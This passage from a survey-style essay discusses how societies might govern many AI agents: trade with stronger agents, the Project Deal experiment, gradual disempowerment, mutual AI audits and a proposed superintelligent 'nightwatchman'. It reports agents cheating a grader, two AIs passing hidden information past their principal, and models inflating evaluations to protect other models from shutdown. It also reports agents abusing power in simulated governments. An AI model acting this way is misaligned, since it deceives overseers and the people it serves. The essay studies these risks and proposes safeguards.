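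Objections also have to come early and reach the right place. In Vaid's experiments, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18, while a note placed above an honest agent's code in the record made almost no difference. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record already marked it as accepted. The whistleblowers in the theorem-proving experiment faced the latter situation, because the grader had accepted the false proofs before they objected. When the cheat was unlabelled, a second warning reduced cheating further. With one cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. These results support passing the first objection on quickly so that others can confirm it, and freezing disputed work until someone has checked it.

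The same protection would also help an attacker, because an agent that never changes its position may be an honest dissenter or one planted to tip the group. If persistence alone could change the outcome, a few planted agents could take over, as they did in the naming game. An agent that repeats an objection should therefore not get extra votes.

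## Trade between people and more capable agents

AI agents that check each other's accounts and punish each other's broken promises could still leave people badly off, because each agent may be able to outwit the person it is selling to. As agents take over more buying, selling and hiring, people will have to deal with them directly, often as the less capable side.

### Trading partners instead of a ruler

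The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, is optimistic about trade between people and more capable agents. In *Gaming the Future*, written with Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, Duettmann (2024) proposes that people and AI systems should coexist through property, contracts and trade, with nobody in overall charge.

*Welcome New Players*, the Foresight Institute's book chapter on AI, treats civilisation as a superintelligence that already exists, because it combines the intelligence of people and institutions to solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Civilisation serves human interests because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation, and it has survived thousands of years of testing. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson would rather admit new members to this system than replace it with one aligned AI. They compare it to well-designed software,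 in which specialised pieces of code send one another requests under a few fixed rules and no piece holds all of the program's knowledge.

They also think that trying to build a singleton is dangerous even if the attempt fails. A nuclear power that believes a rival's AI will soon be able to take over the world has a reason to attack first, whether or not such an AI is possible.

### Why both sides should gain

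Duettmann defines a voluntary action as one that depends only on the actor's own internal logic, so the actor is free to take part or not. For people, this amounts to consent. People usually consent only when they expect to benefit, so voluntary dealings should tend to produce Pareto-preferred changes, which make at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

Each party to a trade judges the benefit by its own standards, so the proposal avoids a large part of the alignment problem. A person can sell electricity to an AI system without sharing or even understanding its goals, much as a baker can sell bread to someone of another religion.

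Duettmann calls this a rule of thumb, and it has gaps. Both sides compare a deal with their alternatives, so a person with no alternatives may be right to accept a terrible offer. A deal can also harm people who had no part in it, like the diners who couldn't find a table because other people's agents had made phantom reservations.

The weaker side can gain from trade even if the stronger side is better at everything. Suppose an AI agent can draft 100 contracts or translate 100 letters in a day, and a person can draft one contract or translate five letters. If the agent drafts a contract in exchange for three translated letters, it gets three letters in the time it would have taken to translate one. The person gets the contract by translating three letters, when drafting it would have taken as long as translating five. Economists call this comparative advantage, and the Foresight Institute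 uses it to explain why very advanced AI systems might still have reason to trade with people.

The weaker side also needs protection from theft, force and broken promises. The book's main protection is to have many participants, each small compared with the rest of the world, so that each depends on the others and has a reason to uphold the rules. The book admits that this reason could disappear if one participant grew nearly as large as all the others combined.

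Computer security should hold however clever the attacker is. A program without permission to move money out of an account can't move it by being persuasive. Machines able to use physical force would have to keep one another in check. Contracts could be written as open-source agents, whose code both sides can read. Alice's agent might release her half of a project as soon as Bob's half arrives, and Bob could read the code in advance to confirm this. However, the Foresight Institute warns that agents able to bind themselves like this may learn to cooperate with one another better than people can.

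None of these protections stops a person from freely signing a bad contract.

### Bad bargains and unwanted partners

A reader of the book's online version on LessWrong, a discussion site, compared people's prospects to those of orangutans. Voluntary exchange has been very good for people, but orangutans gain nothing from it. Orangutans can do things that people can't, yet they contribute nothing to the human economy. Similarly, a person no longer adds anything to a chess computer, so the best player in the world is not a person working with one.

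The same reader argued that people make systematic mistakes, so they will accept some trades that harm them. For example, a buyer who always overestimates how often washing machines break will pay too much for a warranty. A far more capable seller could find each customer's particular mistakes and design offers around them. Protecting the customer would require someone to know which trades are good for people, even when those people disagree, and that is a large part of the alignment problem that voluntary exchange was supposed to avoid.

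Supervising the negotiations may not help much. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment in which an AI adviser had negative inside information about Microsoft and instructions not to disclose it. When asked about the company's shares, it talked about clouds on the horizon. People found the answer cryptic, but a second AI worked out the hidden warning and changed its investment advice. Two agents could pass information the same way in front of the person paying for both.

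The Foresight Institute argues that people need not fare as badly with advanced AI systems as animals have with people. It attributes people's terrible treatment of animals to the lack of voluntary institutions between species, and says people can set boundaries before advanced AI systems arrive. People can indeed own land and sue trespassers, which animals cannot, but property rights protect people only if they are enforced. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a response to the institute's book, points out that AI systems might maintain checks and balances among themselves and still act as an unchecked government towards people.

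Comparative advantage also shows only that some trade will benefit both sides, not that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. In the example above, the agent's time was scarce. If an operator can run another copy for $10 a day, competition may push the price of a translated letter down to 10 cents, and the person's five letters will earn 50 cents. The book's last chapter, the Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who expects most of humanity's distant descendants to live near subsistence if they can multiply freely. Most members of a society could therefore be very poor even if all its trade is voluntary.

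### An office market with unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when people trade through agents of unequal ability. In December 2025, 69 employees offered their own belongings for sale, with $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then bargained on the company's messaging system without consulting them again.

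Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the all-Opus versions was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

In a mixed market, people completed about two more deals with Opus as their agent than with Haiku. Anthropic found that among items sold in more than one version of the market, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average and bought it for $2.45 less. Each gap was about a fifth of the median price of $12. The same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

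Participants could do little about this through their instructions. Some told their agents to bargain hard, but doing so had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold or on the prices they paid. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews.

People who got the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

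In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the naming-game experiments, attributes this to people seeing the deal they got but not the deal they might have got. However, Anthropic showed Project Deal participants their results from all four versions before asking for a ranking, a comparison people usually can't make in a real market. Some may have cared more about which items they received than about a few dollars. The sample was also too small to reveal anything but a strong preference, since at least 20 of the 28 would have had to favour Opus for a statistically significant result.

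Project Deal is consistent with the claim that voluntary trade benefits both sides. Suppose the bike's owner would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $80. Any price in between leaves both better off, and together they gain $50. At $65, the seller gets $35 of that gain. At the weaker agent's price of $38, the seller still benefits but gets only $8, and the buyer gets the rest.

Resentment of lopsided deals normally gives people some defence against them. The Foresight Institute's *Skim the Manual* treats this resentment as an obstacle to cooperation, since Bob may reject a deal that would benefit him if Alice gains too much from it. But a person known to walk away from unfair offers tends to receive better ones. This defence depends on noticing the unfairness, and the fairness ratings suggest that participants did not notice it.

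The experiment was a mild test in most respects. The participants were colleagues who volunteered, the stakes were low, and nobody was trying to cheat. Anthropic warns that companies may give their agents very different incentives. Both models came from the same developer, and the gap between a future agent and an unassisted person could be far larger. However, the participants had agreed not to intervene, whereas a real customer could insist on approving each purchase. Such approval might have stopped one agent from buying a snowboard identical to one the participant already owned.

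### Text that models prefer

A person who trades without an agent may face a further disadvantage if the buyer uses one. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favour things that other language models have described. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then chose between a human-written and a model-written description of each item. Each pair appeared in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

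Model-written text might simply be better, so Laurito and colleagues also asked people to choose without telling them who had written what.

| Items | Writer of the model's version | People who preferred it | Models that preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
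| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The difference is largest for products, where most people preferred the human version, and disappears for films that GPT-3.5 described. Only 13 people took part, with six judging each kind of item, so the human figures are rough.

The models seem to have similar preferences. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used the same data to check whether each model favoured its own writing over other models' writing. This preference averaged about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the true average is probably no more than about 4. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the calculations use public data. All five models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

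A shared taste makes it easier for a seller to adapt, because a description polished by any popular model should appeal to buyers' agents built on the others. But a seller who won't or can't use a model will tend to do badly with all of these agents. If each model favoured only its own prose, a plainly written advertisement might do badly with one buyer's agent and well with the next. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of avoiding this disadvantage a "gate tax", meaning that people must pay for a good model to get fair treatment from other people's models.

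No company decided to impose this tax. Baronchelli similarly argues that, for agents' deals in general, nobody authorises the usual prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of bargains, although an owner authorises each one. Someone who loses out because of those terms may have nobody to appeal to.

### A state that no longer needs its people

People in an office market have something to sell. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when they don't. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because these systems could not function without people. People influence them deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company, and also just by being needed. A shopper can reliably buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and the shopper has money because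 someone needs the shopper's work too. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy's output.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both kinds of influence without any AI system rebelling. Their account of the state shows how.

1. **Taxes.** Most governments live largely on what their citizens earn, so they have reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to them. As AI does more of the work, more tax comes from the profits of AI companies. States that live on oil revenue offer a precedent, since they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.
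2. **Force.** Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Automated surveillance and weapons make fewer such people necessary, and could let a government stop a protest before it starts.
3. **Law.** Officials and judges use discretion when they apply rules to people. If AI systems draft, interpret and apply the law, it may become too complicated for citizens to use or challenge without an AI of their own.
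4. **Elections.** Voting can continue throughout. But a government that no longer needs voters as taxpayers, soldiers or clerks loses less by ignoring them, and politicians may rely on AI advice that they can't evaluate.

Competition pushes governments to automate. A country that keeps human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that replaces them, and automation would at first bring benefits such as less crime and better public services.

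Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check, because the same cause weakens human influence over all of them, a correlated failure on the scale of a society. Using one system to correct another can also make things worse. If people lose their jobs and the state supports them with taxes on AI companies, they lose their economic leverage over the state while it gains leverage over them.

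The precedent of oil offers some hope. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state's institutions can outlast its need for its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, and no country has yet been able to do without its people in all these ways at once. Kulveit and colleagues are therefore extrapolating from partial cases.

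Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow the process down. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that ruins it, and the prospect of losing control to AI could similarly set off major political conflict long before anyone loses control.

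The criticism goes a little too far, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička is right that they can't assume the companies would win. The outcome probably depends on timing. A general strike is a powerful threat while an economy runs on human labour, but it will achieve little once machines can do the strikers' jobs.

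### Ownership, rights and representatives

People who can't sell their labour might live on what they own. For example, a government could give every citizen shares in AI companies, which might become enormously profitable. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people comfortable but doubt that it would preserve their influence. They cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

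Suppose people and AI-run companies start with equal wealth, and people's wealth grows by 5% a year while the companies' grows by 20%. After 20 years, people are more than two and a half times as rich as before, but their share of the total has fallen from 50% to about 6%. They could avoid this by owning the fast-growing companies, as a landowner could have invested in cotton mills. That works only if the companies sell shares to the public and shareholders' votes control what the companies do. If AI systems make decisions too quickly for shareholders to follow, people may own the companies without controlling them.

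A smaller share can eventually threaten people's basic needs. AI companies would compete with households for land, energy and raw materials, and could outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who consider the possibility that people could no longer afford necessities and would be too weak to defend their property.

Another reply is to give AI systems legal rights. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect some advanced systems to have goals that conflict with people's, which could lead to violence. They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides find peaceful trade more attractive than fighting. Their proposal is close to the Foresight Institute's, but their main aim is to prevent a war.

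Kulveit and colleagues suggest almost the opposite. Their possible remedies include restricting AI systems' ownership of assets and participation in markets. An AI system with property has something to lose from a conflict, but it can also accumulate wealth and use it to gain political influence. Rights for AI systems therefore look better if the main risk is a sudden attack than if it is a slow loss of human influence. They also give a system little reason for restraint if people have nothing it wants to buy.

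People could also have their own AI representatives. Kulveit and colleagues propose delegates that would argue for a person's interests and could keep up with other AI systems. Project Deal suggests this can work for simple trades, and 46% of the participants who were asked said they would pay for such a service. But the agents' unequal results show that a delegate isn't enough if the other side has a better one. A government could provide everyone with a good delegate, though wealthy people and companies would probably still buy better ones.

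A delegate also has to be loyal to its owner. The company that supplies it may also sell agents to the other side, or earn a commission on every sale. A good delegate could have got the full $65 for the bike, but it can't help an owner who has nothing that anyone wants. It might do more for such a person in politics, by explaining a proposed law or finding others with the same complaint, provided the state still has to listen.

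Kulveit and colleagues also list more direct limits, such as requiring people to make critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. They expect these limits to at most delay people's loss of influence, because each one means giving up some of AI's benefits, and companies and countries that ignore it will gain an advantage. They want researchers to track this loss as it happens, for example by measuring AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

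Anthropic discovered the price gap only because it sold the same belongings several times through different agents. A consumer organisation could regularly run similar tests in real markets and publish the results, so that people with weaker agents would learn how much they were losing.

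## AI systems that audit one another in government

A consumer organisation can publish evidence that people with weaker agents get worse deals, but it can't order anyone to fix the problem, whereas public bodies often can. In a 2026 *Science* article, Evans and colleagues propose that governments run their own AI systems to audit companies' systems and one another's.

Each auditing system would have distinct, declared values, such as transparency, equity or due process. A labour department's system might check a company's hiring algorithm for bias, while a court's system might check whether a government agency's automated risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Companies' systems would also check the government's, following Madison's reasoning in *Federalist 51*. Without such auditors, Evans and colleagues expect regulators to be badly outmatched, as when a financial regulator sends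 business graduates with spreadsheets to catch collusion among AI trading platforms.

They call the general approach institutional alignment because it relies on institutions to constrain AI systems. They contrast it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. They compare that method to a parent correcting a child and argue that it can't scale to billions of agents. It does scale in one sense, because a developer can train a model once and run any number of copies. But training doesn't determine who should hear a complaint when those copies harm someone.

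### From a complaint to a remedy

Evans and colleagues describe the hiring audit in a single sentence. American employment law gives a fuller idea of how one could work.

The law prohibits unjustified disparate impact, which occurs when a job requirement disadvantages people of one race or sex, for example, and the employer can't show that the job needs it. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a case from 2021. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Burrows then chaired, won relief for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because of a test. Many of them had already done the work successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test was related to the job.

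Now suppose a company uses an AI tool to screen applicants for an accounting job, and the tool marks down gaps in work history. It rejects a woman who spent three years caring for a parent, and she complains to the labour department. The case might proceed like this:

| Stage | What the department's AI system does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Finds other complaints about the same employer or tool | Whether to open a case |
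| Evidence | Lists the records it needs | Whether to order the employer and the tool's vendor to hand them over |
| Outcomes | Compares how often the tool recommends men and women | Which applicants to compare, and how large a gap matters |
| Relevance to the job | Tests whether gaps in work history predict poor performance, and looks for fairer alternatives | Whether the employer's explanation justifies the gap |
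| Remedy | Works out which applicants a corrected tool would have recommended | What the company must do, with a right of appeal to a court |
| Follow-up | Repeats the comparison on new applications | Whether to close the case |

American regulators compare outcomes using the four-fifths rule, which flags a job when one group's recommendation rate is below 80% of the rate for the most-recommended group. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for the accounting job and the tool recommends 400 men and 240 women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, so the rule flags the job.

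The result depends heavily on which applications the auditor compares. Suppose the same tool also screens for a customer service job, with the same number of applicants, and recommends 400 women and 240 men. Across both jobs, it recommends 32% of applicants of each sex, so the disparity disappears.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a similar result in a study of 4 million real applications to 1,700 job postings, all screened by one vendor's tool. The researchers found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool failed the four-fifths rule for their group. When they pooled all the vendor's recommendations, they found no adverse impact. A vendor has reason to prefer the pooled figure, so an official should choose the comparison before anyone sees the results.

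Failing the four-fifths rule doesn't prove that the company broke the law, because the requirement may be justified. *The Right Time For Bias And Validation Testing For AI Is Now*, published on the legal news site Mondaq, distinguishes a bias audit, which compares outcomes between groups, from validation testing, which checks whether a tool measures what the job requires. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually pass a bias audit but always fail validation. Validation is also harder to automate because the company has performance records only for people it hired, so its data can't show how the rejected applicants would have done.

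### Keeping people in charge of the audit

The last column of the table means little if officials approve whatever the system recommends. Montgomery (2026) describes this problem among employers in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*. A human reviewer often sees a hiring tool's recommendation without its reasoning, and works in a process designed to handle applications quickly. The record then shows a human decision, even if approval was the only practical option. Montgomery calls this "agency without authority". A labour official who had to sign hundreds of automated findings each day would be in the same position.

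In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) object to the habit of adding another algorithm whenever an existing one causes problems. They argue that each new layer leaves people less room to act, so humans should continue to lead audits. Evans and colleagues also want people to stay involved, but they trust AI auditors more.

Almeida and colleagues accept that manual checks and periodic reviews can't keep up with automated decisions, and nobody could compare 4 million applications by hand. Human oversight is still possible if software does the counting and officials choose what to count, hear both sides and decide what to do. That would require enough officials to examine the contested cases properly, which would make the system slower and more expensive than its supporters may hope.

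People in charge can also misuse their position. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the rule against disparate impact, and that the Justice Department has claimed in an opinion that the rule makes employers favour some groups over others. Burrows disagrees with that claim because the law protects every group and allows job-related requirements. Whoever is right, an administration that dislikes the rule could change the declared values of its labour department's system with a new instruction. Human inspectors given such an order might object, resign or talk to reporters, but the system would probably stop looking for disparate impact.

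Mutual audit offers some protection if the auditors answer to different authorities. A court's AI system could report that the labour department had stopped investigating a whole class of complaints, and applicants could still sue. But if every public auditor answers to the same president, giving them different values won't make them independent.

### Do roles matter more than who fills them?

Evans and colleagues argue that, as in a courtroom, an agent's identity matters less than its ability to follow a "role protocol", the duties and limits that come with a role. If they are right, a government could replace the model in an auditing role without losing the protection the role provides.

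Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested part of this idea in a simulated mining settlement called Copperhollow. Its agents draw water, dig ore and haul it away. Software compares everything they attempt with the actual state of the settlement, then either enters the act in a permanent record or refuses it. Before the experiments, the researchers specified five properties that they would check:

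- There is only one accepted history.
- Every invalid act meets a refusal with a stated reason.
- Agents can recover their duties from the official record alone.
- The institution never accepts the same work twice.
- It never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

The researchers replaced the original agents, which followed fixed rules, with agents running on the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash, and compared 12 runs of each kind. In a quiet week, the institution accepted 321 to 429 acts from the new agents and 16 to 18 from the old ones. When the agents wanted something that another had reserved, the old ones tried about 41 times per run, while the new ones stopped after one to three attempts. All five properties held in every run despite these differences.

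They also held when the researchers shut down the language-model agents partway through their work and restarted them with no memory. The restarted agents learned their duties from the record.

In another test, Marsden and colleagues told the original agents about a load of ore that didn't exist. Agents that accepted the report made roughly 900 attempts per run to act on it, while agents set to distrust the source made none. The institution refused all 5,455 attempts, which kept the falsehood out of the record but couldn't stop the agents from wasting time.

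A sceptic could say that the properties held because the researchers designed the software to enforce them. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, but still need to test whether they do so under pressure. This is a good answer for four of the properties, but the fifth was never really tested, because all 2,581 of the language-model agents' claims of completed work were true. Nobody rewarded the agents for getting around the institution either, whereas a company facing a large fine would have a strong reason to try.

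The experiment also replaced only the agents under the institution's authority, not the software that judged them. Because the settlement was simulated, that software could look up what had really happened, whereas a labour department has no way to check whether a rejected applicant would have been a good accountant.

Another set of runs kept the agents fixed and changed the institution. Saboteurs cut the supports in a mine at night, and a tribunal had to explain the collapses that followed. If the records showed that an alarm had appeared suddenly, the tribunal examined the site more closely. It blamed an innocent agent in 44 of 107 cases without that information, and in only 4 with it.

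This kind of failure can be hard to see from outside. When half of the records lost the information, false accusations rose about tenfold, but the tribunal reached as many verdicts as before and one indicator of its health improved. Anyone auditing an auditor would therefore need to examine both its verdicts and how it handles evidence.

### Seven governments and three models

In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) varied both the institution and the model. They turned seven historical governments into arrangements of AI agents, each with its own roles and path for passing work along. They gave every arrangement the same 23 short office tasks, such as drafting emails and managing calendars, and also tested a single agent. The table shows the average score out of 100.

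| Arrangement | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China: a chain of specialists | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet Union: a chain of specialists | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire: a longer chain | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China: one reviewer who can return work | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| United States: five reviews, any of which can end the job | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
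| Edo Japan: separate domains working in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens: seven voters and majority rule | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

Scores differed by 57 to 61 points between arrangements, depending on the model. On a second set of 104 longer tasks, the difference was 8 to 12 points. Fei and colleagues conclude that the choice of arrangement strongly affects performance but that no arrangement is best for every model.

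Their figures seem to contradict the claim that roles matter more than which models fill them. Averaged over all eight arrangements of roles, the best and worst models were 41 points apart on the short tasks. Averaged over the three models, the best and worst arrangements were 26 points apart. On the longer tasks, the gap was 31 points between models and 8 points between arrangements.

In the Tang China arrangement, a reviewer could reject a plan and send it back for revision. This role can help or do harm depending on the model. The arrangement scored higher than any other with MiniMax, but with Kimi the reviewer sometimes rejected plans for the same task 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the 32-step limit without approval. A labour department that replaced the model in its auditing system could have the same problem if the new auditor returned every company's evidence as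 inadequate and no case reached an official.

These tasks measured competence, not honesty, so they can't show which arrangement would best restrain an official who wanted to abuse power. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) came closer to testing this by having agents play institutions such as a treasury or a parliament. It used three simplified systems of government, and an AI judge checked 28,112 transcript segments for rule-breaking and abuse. The labels below come from the experiment and don't describe real countries.

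| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures are the share of runs with at least one failure. The "socialist" system, which spread authority and oversight most widely, did best with GPT-5 mini and Claude. S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government matters more than the model, except when a model fails under every system, as Qwen3.5 4B did. They suggest that it was capable enough to overwhelm the safeguards. That seems unlikely, since it is a small model and a larger one from the same family did slightly better. It may simply break rules readily.

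Good institutions can therefore make up for some differences between the agents inside them, but a government can't fill a role with any model it likes. Unlike a court appointing a new judge, it would have to test the whole arrangement again whenever it changed the model.

### Different institutions with different powers

Giving auditors different values affects what they look for but doesn't determine what they can do about it, which is Baronchelli's emphasis. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Hobbes would have put a sovereign above them, but Baronchelli prefers the example of markets, where different institutions hold different powers. For example, an exchange can halt trading, a regulator can fine a trader, and a court can award damages.

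Baronchelli also suggests testing any such arrangement by asking whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach a person with the authority to correct it.

Montgomery recounts that Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement fare after booking. The airline argued before a tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal held the airline responsible.

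Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and every company rejected him. Workday argues that its software only evaluates qualifications and that employers make the decisions, but an employer could reply that it relied on the software. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed Mobley's case against Workday to proceed, including claims that its tools used gaps in work history as a proxy for disability.

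Even an employer that admitted a mistake could reconsider Mobley only for its own job. Stanford HAI warns that when many employers depend on one vendor, the same people can be rejected wherever they apply. A labour department's AI system could find this pattern across 150 employers, but the department would pass Baronchelli's test only if an official had the authority to order the vendor, as well as the employers, to correct it.

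The test misses harms that people don't know about, because they can't complain about them. A rejected applicant sees their own rejection but not the recommendation rates for everyone else, much as participants in Project Deal who had the weaker agent couldn't tell. A labour department should therefore audit widely used tools routinely, without waiting for complaints.

### Auditors may favour other AI systems

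Mutual audit depends on auditors reporting what they find. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that AI models may inflate their evaluations of other models to save them from being shut down. An AI auditor might be similarly lenient towards a hiring tool or another department's auditor.

A government can reduce this risk by giving the labour department's system the hiring records without revealing which system produced them or what would follow from a bad result. Officials could also mix in invented records with a known bias and check whether the auditor reports it. Much of the work doesn't need a language model. An ordinary statistics program, which has no tendency to protect the system being audited, can apply the four-fifths rule.

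These measures work less well when the audit requires judgment, such as deciding whether an employer's explanation is convincing. Someone also has to prepare the invented records and act on the results. Aeon's *Institutions are how we scale up cooperation among millions* points out that appointing guards to enforce cooperation leaves the problem of getting the guards to cooperate. In mutual audit, the guards check one another, which helps only if they don't all have the same reason to ignore misconduct.

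### A few companies supply the models

The labour department, the court and the company under investigation may all rent their models from the same developer, which could then affect all three institutions with one update. If a new version treated gaps in work history as a sign of unreliability, the hiring tool might reject more carers at the same time as the auditor began to classify those rejections as reasonable. The developer could also withdraw its service, or come under audit itself. It would have some of the power of a single overseer, although no law gives it authority over the three institutions.

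Renting AI auditors from several developers would prevent one developer's update from affecting every auditor. It would give less protection against mistakes, because models from different companies share many of their errors. A government could also run a model on its own computers, so the developer couldn't change it remotely or switch it off. The model would still keep any bias from its training.

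In a Cosmos Institute essay quoted in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Alex Chalmers accepts that no system of checks on how people use AI can undo the concentration of power among the companies that make it. But he argues that many institutions with their own powers can still push back. A developer might win over one regulator, but would find it much harder to satisfy courts, professional bodies, universities and several government departments at once. Chalmers thinks freedom can coexist with great power as long as that power is answerable to more than one authority.

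That reply depends on whether the institutions can manage without the developer. A labour department can credibly threaten to cancel a contract only if it has another supplier to turn to. It could keep a second supplier's model running on a sample of its cases, which would show officials when the two models began to disagree and let them switch before a dispute. It would also need inspectors who can still audit a hiring tool themselves, even if slowly, because otherwise it couldn't tell which model is right.

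## The case for one final authority

If a labour department's AI system misses a biased hiring tool, rejected applicants can still sue, and the next audit may find the fault. Distributed checks depend heavily on these later chances to correct a mistake. The best arguments for a single authority start from harms that would leave no such chance.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the think tank Forethought, argues for one final authority in a distant future where people and AI systems settle other stars. Some people hope that settlers will try every kind of society and that each colony will govern itself. Forethought calls this "galactic anarchy" and considers it too dangerous.

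One colony could harm all the others. It could start a race to grab resources in which everyone burns up stars to launch faster probes. It could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all matter in a bubble growing at the speed of light. Forethought cites an estimate of about 25% that anyone could ever do this on purpose. A colony could also create far more suffering than factory farming does, even if only within its own borders. Any one colony may be very unlikely to do such things, but Forethought imagines millions of star systems in each of billions of galaxies and expects some to go wrong.

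On Earth, other countries can threaten a government that behaves like this. Forethought argues that rival powers could not do the same across space. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. Punishing the aggressor would take a lot of resources, so each neighbour would rather improve its own defences and leave the punishment to others. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, outsiders who tried to stop a cruel colony might fail. Nobody would survive vacuum decay to punish whoever caused it.

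Reputation would work badly too. Suppose Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agree that each will spend some resources on what the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep doing his part for about 2 million years before finding out.

Forethought's solution comes from a passing suggestion in a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends how governments should handle superintelligence. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI system, powerful enough to defeat any opposition in the colony that the probe founds. The name refers to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. The AI nightwatchman would have a similarly short list of duties:

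- It stops anyone from seizing others' property, endangering the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale.
- It lets no probe leave without a copy of itself, and none that breaks the rules against wasteful racing.
- It monitors heavy industry and new AI systems so that nobody can build something able to overpower it.
- It enforces contracts between distant parties who ask it to.
- It may also collect taxes for public goods, such as scientific research.

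The colonists would decide everything else. Each colony would have its own nightwatchman, but all the nightwatchmen would enforce the same code, which nobody could resist, so together they would amount to a singleton.

Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be so reliable that the expected number of failures over the whole future is far below one. With a million star systems in each of a billion galaxies, the chance that any one nightwatchman ever fails would have to be far below one in a million billion. Forethought accepts that nobody can achieve this today, but thinks backups, error correction and software with mathematical proofs of correctness may make it possible.

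A proof can only show that software meets its specification, and even a short list of duties is hard to specify. A reader of *AI 2040* notes that its space supplement calls torture and slavery hard to define, and suggests that a superintelligent system may have to work out the exact boundaries. The nightwatchman, or a system like it, might therefore have to help write the law it enforces.

### The drawbacks Forethought admits

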